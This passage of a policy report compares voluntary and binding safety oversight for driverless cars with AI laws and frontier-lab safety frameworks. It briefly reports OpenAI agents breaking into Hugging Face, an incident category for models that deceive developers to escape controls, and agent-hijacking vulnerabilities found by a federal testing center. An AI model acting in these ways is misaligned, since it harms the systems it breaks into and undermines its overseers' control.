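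Other changes fill gaps in the federal reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists miles traveled, hard braking and immobilized vehicles among the data companies must now provide. Police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather, so it has milder options than the suspension it imposed on Cruise.

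A company must also test its vehicles for a minimum distance before it can offer them to the public. For ordinary cars, the minimum is 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. For heavy trucks, each figure is 500,000 miles.

These distances are too short to prove that a car is safe. If a car crashes at an average rate of *r* per mile, and crashes happen independently, the probability that it completes *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*rn*). That probability falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So 50,000 miles without a crash rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 3 in 50,000, or about one crash per 17,000 miles. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed less often than that, once per 62,500 miles. The mileage requirement can screen out a very bad system, but it cannot distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

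The safety case that the company must now also submit is therefore important. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover functional safety (what happens when components fail), the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. A company that thinks a required piece of information doesn't apply must explain why. As Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out, the DMV will evaluate the substance of the safety case, which NHTSA does not do for self-assessments.

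In 2020, NHTSA refused to require and evaluate self-assessments because developers did not agree on how to judge safety. The California DMV also acknowledges that there is no single standard, but it has companies explain which standards and methods they used. It can then judge each explanation, with help from outside experts if necessary.

The DMV asks for a comprehensive description of the safety case and of how the evidence supports it, but does not require companies to submit all the evidence, which could be highly technical and voluminous. This is less than the term "safety case" suggests, though the DMV can request more. It also has wide discretion, because a company has to show that its vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, as Covington notes. The rules were only months old in October 2026, and the Teamsters union in California had promised to challenge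 them in court.

### AI laws that turn promises into duties

AI developers have begun to face a similar mix of compulsory publication and incident reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose in it the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

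The law prohibits developers from breaking their own frameworks or making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It therefore gives the attorney general a power over published safety documents that NHTSA never had over self-assessments. Developers still write the frameworks, however, and the law sets no minimum level of safety for them. If a framework is vague, violations are harder to detect.

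In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this and said that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. They disagreed about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, so a watchdog's accusation has no legal effect on its own.

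New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives developers less time to report an incident and sets higher penalties for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could look for differences between written policy and daily practice like those investigators found at Uber.

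The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. All must publish a summary of their training content, although providers of some open models are exempt from other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how a provider can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and to publish summaries where necessary. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines must still meet its legal duties, unlike a company that ignores NHTSA's invitation. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, signed the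 code.

| Law | Must publish | Must report | Maximum penalty | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
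| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Serious incidents, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines since August 2026 |

The American penalties for AI developers are low compared with those for vehicles. A company that withholds a single crash report could owe NHTSA $27,874 a day, which after 36 days would exceed SB 53's maximum for one violation. An AI developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $300 million in Europe for a violation that costs at most $1 million in California.

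The public will probably also learn less from AI incident reports than it does from crash reports. NHTSA publishes crash data every month and names each company. California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymized summary once a year, starting in 2027. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report might show others how to repeat an attack. But readers of an anonymized summary won't be able to see which developer has had the most incidents, or compare a developer's own account with what it told the state.

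SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other categories cover harm from a catastrophic risk and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in would have been reportable only under the deception category, and whether it fits there is debatable. An AI system, like a driverless car that blocks an ambulance, can do something alarming that its developer has no clear duty to report.

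## What changes of administration did to the guidance

The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that a new government can rewrite or abandon a voluntary arrangement. Abandonment can also happen gradually and without announcement. Suppose an agency recommends that companies test their cars at night. A new administration can delete the recommendation. It can keep the text but shift its priorities, so that officials stop asking companies about night driving. Or it can fail to update the guidance when companies start driving in snow, so that the only advice is still about darkness.

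A rewrite is the easiest of these changes to notice because anyone can compare the old and new versions. An agency can neglect its guidance without announcing anything or taking the document offline, which makes neglect the hardest to notice.

### The rewrite of 2017

NHTSA first asked for safety assessments in September 2016, in the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which the Obama administration issued four months before it left office. The policy asked each company to send NHTSA a letter stating whether it met the guidance on each of fifteen points, did not meet it, or considered the point not applicable. A company official would sign each answer. NHTSA wanted the letter at least four months before the company began testing a new system on public roads, and a new letter after any update that materially changed the answers. Sending the letter was voluntary, but NHTSA said it might later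 require it.

The Trump administration replaced this policy with ADS 2.0 on September 12, 2017. NHTSA dropped privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification, which left twelve elements. Other changes weakened the assessment more. Companies would now publish a document instead of submitting a signed letter. The four-month wait was removed, and Insurance Journal's *A Vision for Safety 2.0* lists among the changes a clarification that companies need not wait to test or deploy their systems. NHTSA also reduced the three suggested answers to two. A company could state that it had considered an element or that the element did not apply, but it could no longer choose an answer admitting that it did not meet the guidance.

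The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, welcomed ADS 2.0. In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, it reports that the agency cut the policy from four sections to two. One of the deleted sections discussed new powers for NHTSA, including approval of vehicles before they go on the market. NHTSA described ADS 2.0 as "a nonregulatory approach".

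Within eight months of a different party taking office, its officials had replaced the 2016 assessment with a weaker one. Because the 2016 version lasted less than a year, it left no useful record of how many companies would have signed a letter admitting that they fell short.

### Nine years with the same text

After 2017, the Department of Transportation published several more policy papers, none of which changed the self-assessment.

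| Date | Step | President | Effect on the self-assessment | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Federal Automated Vehicles Policy | Obama | Created it, with fifteen points | New text |
| September 2017 | ADS 2.0 | Trump | Cut it to twelve elements and ended the signed letter | Rewrite |
| October 2018 | AV 3.0 | Trump | None | Shift in priorities |
| January 2020 | AV 4.0 | Trump | None | Shift in priorities |
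| January 2021 | Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan | Trump | None | Shift in priorities |
| 2021 to 2024 | No new guidance on automated driving | Biden | None | Neglect, while NHTSA worked on other measures |
| April 2025 | AV Framework | Trump | None | Shift in priorities |
| July 2026 | NHTSA announces new technical guidance | Trump | Not yet known | Start of a rewrite |

AV 3.0 extended the department's policy to trucks, buses and other surface transport. It builds on ADS 2.0 but does not replace it, according to the announcement, *USDOT Releases New Guidance for Automated Vehicles*. AV 4.0, *Ensuring American Leadership in Automated Vehicle Technologies* (2020), set out ten principles for the whole federal government. The 2021 plan appeared nine days before Trump left office and described how the department would pursue goals such as transparency and more modern regulations.

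The Biden administration left ADS 2.0 in place and worked on other measures. NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021 and proposed AV STEP in January 2025, days before the administration ended.

The three principles of the second Trump administration's AV Framework are to prioritize the safety of vehicles already on the road, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. In a July 2026 notice, NHTSA summarized its work under the framework. The summary included exemptions, crash reporting, amendments to old standards, workshops and an international regulation, but not self-assessments. A workshop in November 2025 included a discussion of what a safety case should contain, so NHTSA was still interested in companies' evidence but was looking for it outside the self-assessments.

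The self-assessment went unrevised through two changes of party in the White House, in 2021 and 2025. Both parties share the blame for that, although the U.S. Department of Transportation, in announcing its September 2026 strategy, blamed the previous administration for inaction on automated vehicles. Of the about 106 months between the publication of ADS 2.0 and the announcement of its successor, Trump was president for about 58 and Biden for 48.

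The scheme probably lasted partly because it cost NHTSA almost nothing and required nothing of companies, so no administration gained much by ending it. Measures that placed real demands on companies changed more. NHTSA has amended the crash-reporting order three times, most recently to reduce the paperwork, and it withdrew AV STEP before the program began.

Durability is therefore a poor measure of a voluntary scheme's success. A document can last through several governments because it is useful, or because nobody in power cares enough to change it. The crash-reporting order is a better example of a measure lasting because it is useful. It also survived a change of party, despite companies' complaints about the burden, and NHTSA now plans to make it a permanent regulation.

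### How the guidance aged

NHTSA's advice on what a car should do after a crash shows the harm of neglect. Under ADS 2.0, companies should consider how to return the vehicle to a safe state immediately after a crash, with possible actions that depend on the crash's severity and include "moving the vehicle to a safe position off the roadway". In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over after a crash.

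The guidance did not cause this, and it is broad enough to let a car stay where it is. But after the crash, NHTSA had an obvious reason to add a warning that a car should check for people underneath or nearby before it moves. It could have added this in one sentence, without agreed performance tests or a new law. Instead, NHTSA left the passage unchanged and repeated the suggestion in its 2025 filing.

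The guidance also says little about remote assistance, in which staff in an operations center help a driverless car that can't determine how to proceed. ADS 2.0 mentions remote dispatchers mainly to recommend that they be able to see the vehicle's status at all times. It doesn't cover how many cars one person should assist, or what a car should do if the connection fails while it waits for advice. Few companies had to answer these questions in 2017, but robotaxi companies now do.

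When NHTSA renewed the scheme in 2025, it rejected the improvements that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the NTSB had proposed. One reason was that no revision of ADS 2.0 was underway, even though NHTSA could have started one itself.

The renewal also shows that the change of government in January 2025 had little effect on the scheme. NHTSA asked for comments under Biden in October 2024 and completed its filing in 2025. Its *30 day notice* requested three more years for the existing scheme.

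### The successor to ADS 2.0

On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced that it was updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency lists the update last among five actions. The first allowed Zoox to deploy robotaxis commercially. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) calls the package the most significant recalibration of federal oversight of automated vehicles in years.

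The new guidance will cover interactions with emergency responders, remote assistance, behavior after a crash, and safety management systems, which are companies' organized processes for finding and reducing risks. Fischer also lists software updates delivered over the internet. These subjects correspond closely to the problems that have appeared since 2017, including the robotaxis that blocked ambulances.

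NHTSA has not published the final document. According to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release draft chapters as they are ready, accept comments for at least a year, and then combine the chapters into one document. If NHTSA waits until the comment period ends, it cannot finish before about the middle of 2027, nearly ten years after ADS 2.0. The agency will discuss the status of the guidance at a workshop scheduled for December 1 and 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

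It is also unclear whether NHTSA will still invite companies to publish self-assessments. Neither its press release nor its summary of the plan mentions them. This may mean little, since both are short and focus on new subjects. But NHTSA has said that the self-assessment is based on ADS 2.0, so if the agency replaces that guidance without mentioning self-assessments, the invitation will lapse.

The national strategy of September 2026, *America Leads* (2026), describes the department's plans through fiscal year 2030, but it leaves the status of ADS 2.0 unclear. Fischer writes that the strategy supersedes the department's policy statements since 2016, which could include ADS 2.0. Yet she also writes that NHTSA is still preparing the successor to ADS 2.0, and NHTSA presents the 2017 guidance as its most recent. Most likely, the strategy replaces the broader policy papers, and ADS 2.0 remains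 in use until the new guidance is ready.

The new guidance could affect companies even if it is voluntary. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that it could show which risks NHTSA considers unreasonable and influence the agency's investigations and enforcement. A company that ignored specific advice about emergency vehicles might then find it harder to defend its design after a crash. The administration may also want more than guidance on safety management systems, one of the subjects. Eight days before NHTSA's announcement, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to make these systems mandatory, according to Mondaq.

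NHTSA can no longer reject proposals for better self-assessments on the grounds that no revision is underway. During the comment period, the insurance institute can repeat its proposal on crash and mileage data, and NHTSA will have to judge it on its merits.

### Federal AI policy since 2023

Federal AI policy went through all three kinds of change in a much shorter time. In October 2023, three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defense, to require developers of very large models to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold for reporting was 10^26 computing operations, which California later used in SB 53.

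Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term and less than 15 months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to require regular reporting, but had not finalized it by then. The reversal was faster and more complete than the 2017 rewrite of the vehicle guidance, in which NHTSA kept a reduced version of the assessment.

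The federal AI Safety Institute's priorities changed instead. The Biden administration created it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop tests and guidance for advanced AI. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission emphasized risks to national security, evaluations of foreign AI systems and opposition to burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to impose standards.

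The center continued to test American models under its new name. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the center had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, they could have let an outsider take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The change of government narrowed the institute's purpose but did not end its technical work with companies, perhaps because security testing suited both administrations.

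The 2023 commitments most closely resemble the vehicle self-assessments. Trump did not need to repeal them, because they were promises by companies and imposed no legal duties. His administration also did not take over checking whether companies kept them. The most detailed measurement of compliance, by Wang and colleagues, used evidence only up to the end of 2024, three weeks before the change of government, so it doesn't show whether companies kept their promises afterward.

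The status of the commitments had become uncertain by March 2025. That month, TechCrunch's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that a page listing them had disappeared from the company's site. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the change. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section explaining how its work matched them.

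The commitments also have no clear end date. The companies meant them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. SB 53 now covers some of these issues, including public reports on dangerous capabilities, but not the labeling of AI-generated images or research on bias. A company could argue that some of its 2023 promises have expired, a critic could reply that all of them apply until Congress acts, and no official is responsible for deciding who is right.

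### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, twenty months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a voluntary agreement of his own, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

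All of the six companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, among the first to sign in 2023, are not among the six. On paper, the accord is better designed than the earlier commitments in one important respect, because it provides for an auditor and the 2023 text did not. Its weakness is that it does not change the companies' legal obligations.

The government took the first visible step after the signing when Trump named Jay Clayton on October 4 to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). No signatory is known to have appointed an auditor under the accord by October 7, but that was only eight days after the signing, so the delay isn't evidence of bad faith. The appointments will show how serious the companies are, particularly if the auditors can publish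 what they find.

The accord also makes it harder to associate voluntary commitments with one party. Biden and Trump both chose them, although Biden also issued a binding order, which Trump later revoked. In both AI and vehicle policy, the use of voluntary arrangements has changed less than their texts.

### When companies change their own promises

A company can also change its commitments without a change of government. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, included a pledge to pause training or delay the release of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which replaced the policy in February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

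Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that stopping alone might not make the world safer, because less careful developers could continue and take the lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic instead promised more disclosure, including roadmaps with public safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

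This argument has some merit. A company that pauses for a year while its rivals continue might lose influence over the technology without reducing overall risk. Withdrawing a promise openly is also more honest than keeping it on a website and breaking it under pressure.

But a pledge to pause is most valuable when pausing would set a developer back, and the new condition removes the pledge in many of those cases. Only one developer at a time can have a significant lead over all its competitors, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause at any time. In a close race, none would have to, even though that is when companies have the strongest reason to rush their safety work.

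Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparency but warned in TIME about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, the company had to act when a model crossed a defined threshold. With more gradual judgments, the danger could grow without any single moment setting off an alarm.

The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold. That promise had no exception for a company without a lead.

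OpenAI had made its own promises more flexible ten months earlier, in April 2025, when it revised its December 2023 safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

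These conditions make the clause stricter than a simple right to copy competitors. But OpenAI would still judge whether they had been met, and every developer could cite another's release as the reason for its own. One careless company could then lead several more careful ones to lower their safeguards.

The revised framework also no longer treated persuasion as a category of severe risk. OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told Fortune that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Within six months, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to the risks in its own framework.

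Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of some fine-tuned models (models adapted with extra training) and that OpenAI's list of changes left this out. Companies can also revise their rules after something goes wrong. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

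NHTSA never asked vehicle developers to make a promise like Anthropic's in their VSSAs, so they had no such promise to withdraw. The VSSAs look more stable than the AI frameworks only because they contain less that a company might want to take back. When Anthropic changed its policy, critics could quote the old pledge and ask for reasons.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law might have forced OpenAI to explain the change that Adler found, though it doesn't prevent companies from weakening their promises. NHTSA has no similar rule for self-assessments.

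## Whether voluntary schemes delayed binding rules

A voluntary scheme delays a binding rule if the rule would have taken effect sooner without it. Suppose a federal performance standard for driverless cars takes effect in 2030, but NHTSA would have had one in force by 2027 if it had never invited companies to write self-assessments. The scheme would then have delayed the standard by three years. Researchers could only estimate that delay, because the 2030 date would be on record but the 2027 date would not. The scheme could also have sped up the standard, if NHTSA learned enough from the self-assessments to finish it early.

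Nine years without a federal standard therefore don't show that the scheme caused a delay. Better evidence would be officials saying they turned down a rule because the scheme already served the same purpose, or companies citing the scheme when they lobbied against a bill. Evidence that similar countries without such a scheme legislated sooner would also help. None of this would be conclusive, since officials may give a convenient reason instead of the real one, and countries differ in many other ways.

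Whether a voluntary scheme delayed binding rules may also depend on the type of rule. A regulator needs little more than a list of questions and a deadline to require safety reports, but it needs a repeatable test with a pass mark to set a performance standard. A voluntary scheme could have delayed compulsory reports for years without affecting a performance standard that nobody yet knew how to write.

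### The bills of 2017

Congress came close to requiring safety assessments just as NHTSA was making its voluntary version easier. On September 6, 2017, six days before NHTSA published ADS 2.0, the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have given NHTSA two years to write a rule requiring developers to submit safety assessments, and would have required companies to send assessment letters in the meantime. It would not have let NHTSA make companies wait for a review before testing or selling their vehicles.

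If the bill had become law by the end of 2017, the rule would have been due around the end of 2019. That was when the NTSB, after investigating the Tempe crash, asked NHTSA for much the same requirement.

The Senate's version, the AV START Act, would also have required safety reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Commerce Committee sent the bill to the full Senate, but it never came up for a floor vote. Several Democratic senators objected that it would override state safety rules before federal rules existed to replace them. Trial lawyers wanted it to restrict arbitration clauses, which send an injured passenger's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. These opponents wanted a stricter law and did not argue that self-assessments had made one unnecessary.

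The industry largely supported the 2017 bills, which would have limited state regulation and let companies deploy many more vehicles that don't meet federal standards. Since most of these companies wanted a law, they were not using the voluntary scheme to prevent one. The bills failed because supporters and opponents could not agree on what else should be in them.

### Where the federal rules stand

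In December 2020, NHTSA published an advance notice on a safety framework for automated driving systems. An agency uses an advance notice to ask the public for comments before it proposes a rule. NHTSA wanted to define, assess and manage the safety of these systems objectively, but left open whether it would do so through regulation, guidance or consumer information. More than five years later, in March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the agency as analyzing the comments.

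House members introduced new versions of the SELF DRIVE Act in later Congresses, most recently in February 2026. Fox News reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had advanced the latest one by 12 votes to 11, but the vote was almost certainly in a subcommittee, because the full committee has more than 50 members. This fits Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Autonomous Vehicles In The US* (2026), which says the bill went to the full committee on February 10 and had shown no sign of advancing by mid-October. Tesla and Honda praised the bill, which would prevent states and cities from prohibiting driverless passenger cars.

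Legislation on driverless trucks got further. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a performance standard for them. A manufacturer would certify that its truck meets the standard through a safety case, with evidence that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. According to FreightWaves, the safety case would have to cover the hardware and software, the conditions in which the truck can operate, a hazard analysis, a cybersecurity plan and a list of abilities, including recognizing school buses and stopping safely when conditions exceed what the system can handle. The bill would also write crash reporting into law and leave the courts to decide who is liable for a crash.

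Several of these subjects were among the twelve elements of ADS 2.0, so legislators may have taken some of their vocabulary from the voluntary guidance. But engineers used most of these concepts anyway.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the truck provisions 62 to 2 on May 22 (Mondaq, 2026), though at least one headline announced that the House had passed them. The full House had still not voted when Land Line published *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), less than two weeks before the existing highway law was due to expire. Land Line expected Congress to extend that law again and leave the matter to the next Congress, which would have to introduce a new bill. The truck provisions have a fair chance of returning, because Land Line also expected Rick Larsen, the Democrat who released the bill jointly with the committee's Republican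 chairman, to become chairman.

| Measure | Furthest step | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 | Passed the House | Expired in January 2019 |
| AV START Act | Reported by a Senate committee | Expired in January 2019 |
| NHTSA's safety framework | Advance notice in December 2020 | Analyzing comments, March 2026 |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Subcommittee vote, 12 to 11 | No movement since February 2026 |
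| BUILD America 250 Act | House committee vote, 62 to 2 | No House floor vote by early December 2026 |
| NHTSA's performance standard | Entry on the federal regulatory agenda | Advance notice planned for October 2026 |

The performance standard is NHTSA's second attempt at what it started in 2020. According to the entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies", the driving tasks a system must be able to handle, and objective tests for each. The entry gives no legal deadline and classifies the rulemaking as deregulatory, apparently because a single federal approach would spare companies from following many different state rules.

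Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency aims to finish the requirements within the current presidential term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The term ends in January 2029, about 27 months after the planned date of the advance notice. NHTSA took two years, from 2020 to 2022, to complete a rule that mostly adapted existing crash-protection standards to driverless vehicles. It now has only slightly more time to develop new tests, and it may have started late. In November, Legal 500's list of NHTSA's recent actions included an October proposal on vehicle lighting but no notice on driving performance.

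NHTSA is also paying for some of the preparatory work. In July 2026 it announced a $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards. The project is to last three years, so unless it delivers its results early, it will end about six months after Morrison's target. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter vehicle rules, warned that the consortium must not replace binding requirements. If NHTSA later puts off its own rule because the industry has adopted the consortium's standards, that will be much better evidence than exists now that voluntary schemes delay binding rules.

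### Other reasons for the wait

NHTSA has also been slow to finish rules that no self-assessment could replace. In 2019, it began work on adapting its crash-avoidance standards to vehicles without manual controls. The industry wanted these changes, and a company can't satisfy or avoid the standards by publishing a document. If the voluntary scheme were the main cause of delay, this work should have gone much faster than the safety framework, but in March 2026 NHTSA was also still analyzing the comments on its 2019 notice. It had finished one of the eleven rulemakings on automated vehicles that the Congressional Research Service lists since 2018.

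This suggests that slow rulemaking explains much of the wait. The lack of agreed tests explains more of it, at least for a performance standard. In Congress, senators from both parties blamed the slow progress of their highway bill on the number of committees that share responsibility for it, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). The Eno Center says neither party has a settled position on drivers' jobs or on overriding state law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also points to low public interest, citing a Gallup poll in which 19 percent of respondents said they would own or lease a self-driving car.

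Germany and Britain legislated before the United States. Germany passed a law in 2017 on cars that can drive themselves but need a human ready to take over, and another in 2021 on driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but the government still had to write many of the detailed regulations and did not expect the full system to be in place before the second half of 2027.

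Britain is poor evidence that voluntary schemes prevent laws, because it also had such a scheme. The government issued a voluntary code of practice for testing in 2015, and the 2019 revision asked companies to publish a short version of their safety case. Parliament still legislated, after a review of more than three years by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms.

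Germany had a different reason to act early. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it, so companies needed a change in the law to put driverless vehicles into regular service. American developers using self-certified cars needed no such approval and could grow without a federal law, which weakened the pressure on Congress. Self-certification may therefore have delayed legislation more than self-assessments did.

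The evidence for delay is stronger for compulsory reports. When NHTSA refused to require them in March 2020, it cited the merits of the voluntary approach, and the rule it rejected needed no new test. NHTSA might have refused anyway, since the Trump administration generally disliked new regulation, but the refusal makes some delay plausible.

### A clearer case of delay

Stronger evidence comes from NHTSA's history with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. In January 2016, Consumer Watchdog, Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety petitioned NHTSA to require it on all light vehicles. Two months later, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety announced a voluntary alternative. NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016) describes a commitment by companies with more than 99 percent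 of the American market to make emergency braking standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022.

In a letter that May, the Center for Auto Safety (2016), one of the petitioners, accused NHTSA of having negotiated with the industry "to avert the proposed rulemaking" and of having settled for a limited version of the technology. The accusation comes from one side of the dispute, but NHTSA's later conduct is consistent with it. The agency rejected the petition in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017) because, according to the summary reproduced in Justia's *Department of Transportation January 25, 2017* (2017), it had already taken significant steps to encourage installation. Those steps included changes to its consumer safety ratings and the companies' commitment.

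In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress ordered a standard for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA adopted one in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

NHTSA took about 30 months to get from the order to the final rule, and then gave companies another 64 months to comply. As a rough estimate, if it had granted the petition in January 2017 and kept to the same pace, the standard would have applied from about November 2024, nearly five years before the 2029 deadline. The delay may grow, because NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move the deadline to September 2031, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report published by Boursorama.

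The estimate generously assumes that NHTSA in 2017 would have worked as fast as it later did under an order from Congress. A standard from that period would probably also have been weaker, since carmakers still suing over the current one say that even today's technology can hardly meet its requirement to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.

The voluntary commitment largely worked. By the end of 2023, all 20 companies had put emergency braking in at least 95 percent of their vehicles, about a year before the hypothetical standard would have required it. NHTSA had predicted in 2016 that the commitment would achieve this three years sooner than a regulation could. Drivers got the equipment sooner but had to wait longer for a guaranteed level of performance. Whether they were better off overall depends on how well the unregulated systems work, which critics say nobody can be sure of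 without a standard.

### Why companies volunteer, and what it costs the public

Economists have studied such bargains mainly in environmental policy. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled a regulator and a company that negotiate while a legislature might act. Suppose a law would cost the company *L*, and would pass with probability *p* if the negotiations failed. The company's expected cost from refusing is *pL*, so it accepts any voluntary burden *v* as long as

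*v* ≤ *pL*.

If a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40 percent chance of passing, the company will accept a voluntary agreement that costs it up to 40. If the chance falls to 10 percent, it will accept a cost of no more than 10. A regulator who wants a demanding agreement therefore needs a credible threat of legislation.

The company would accept a burden of at most 40. A regulator that can make a final offer may get all of it. A company in the stronger bargaining position will offer much less, just enough for the regulator to prefer a certain small improvement to an uncertain large one. In this model, a successful agreement always takes the place of the law. The public loses if the regulator accepts a burden of 5 when the threat of legislation could have secured 40.

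The braking commitment fits the model well. NHTSA had a petition pending, had issued many equipment standards before and negotiated with the whole industry at once. The self-assessment fits poorly. NHTSA estimates that a self-assessment costs $70,596. If a binding law would have cost each developer $10 million, a 1 percent chance of the law would have been enough to justify that expense, which is 0.7 percent of $10 million. Yet most developers on NHTSA's list did not publish a self-assessment.

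The one-company model leaves out a problem that arises with 59 companies. Suppose the chance of a law would fall from 40 percent to zero if all 59 published, with each contributing equally. One company's document then lowers the chance by about 0.68 percentage points, which is worth $68,000 to that company, slightly less than the document costs. The other 58 documents would be worth about $3.9 million to the same company, even if it wrote nothing. A company that cares only about avoiding the law would leave the work to the others. The $10 million figure is invented, but companies in any large industry would have an incentive to free-ride. In the braking talks, each of the 20 companies had more influence on the outcome, and a refusal would have been conspicuous.

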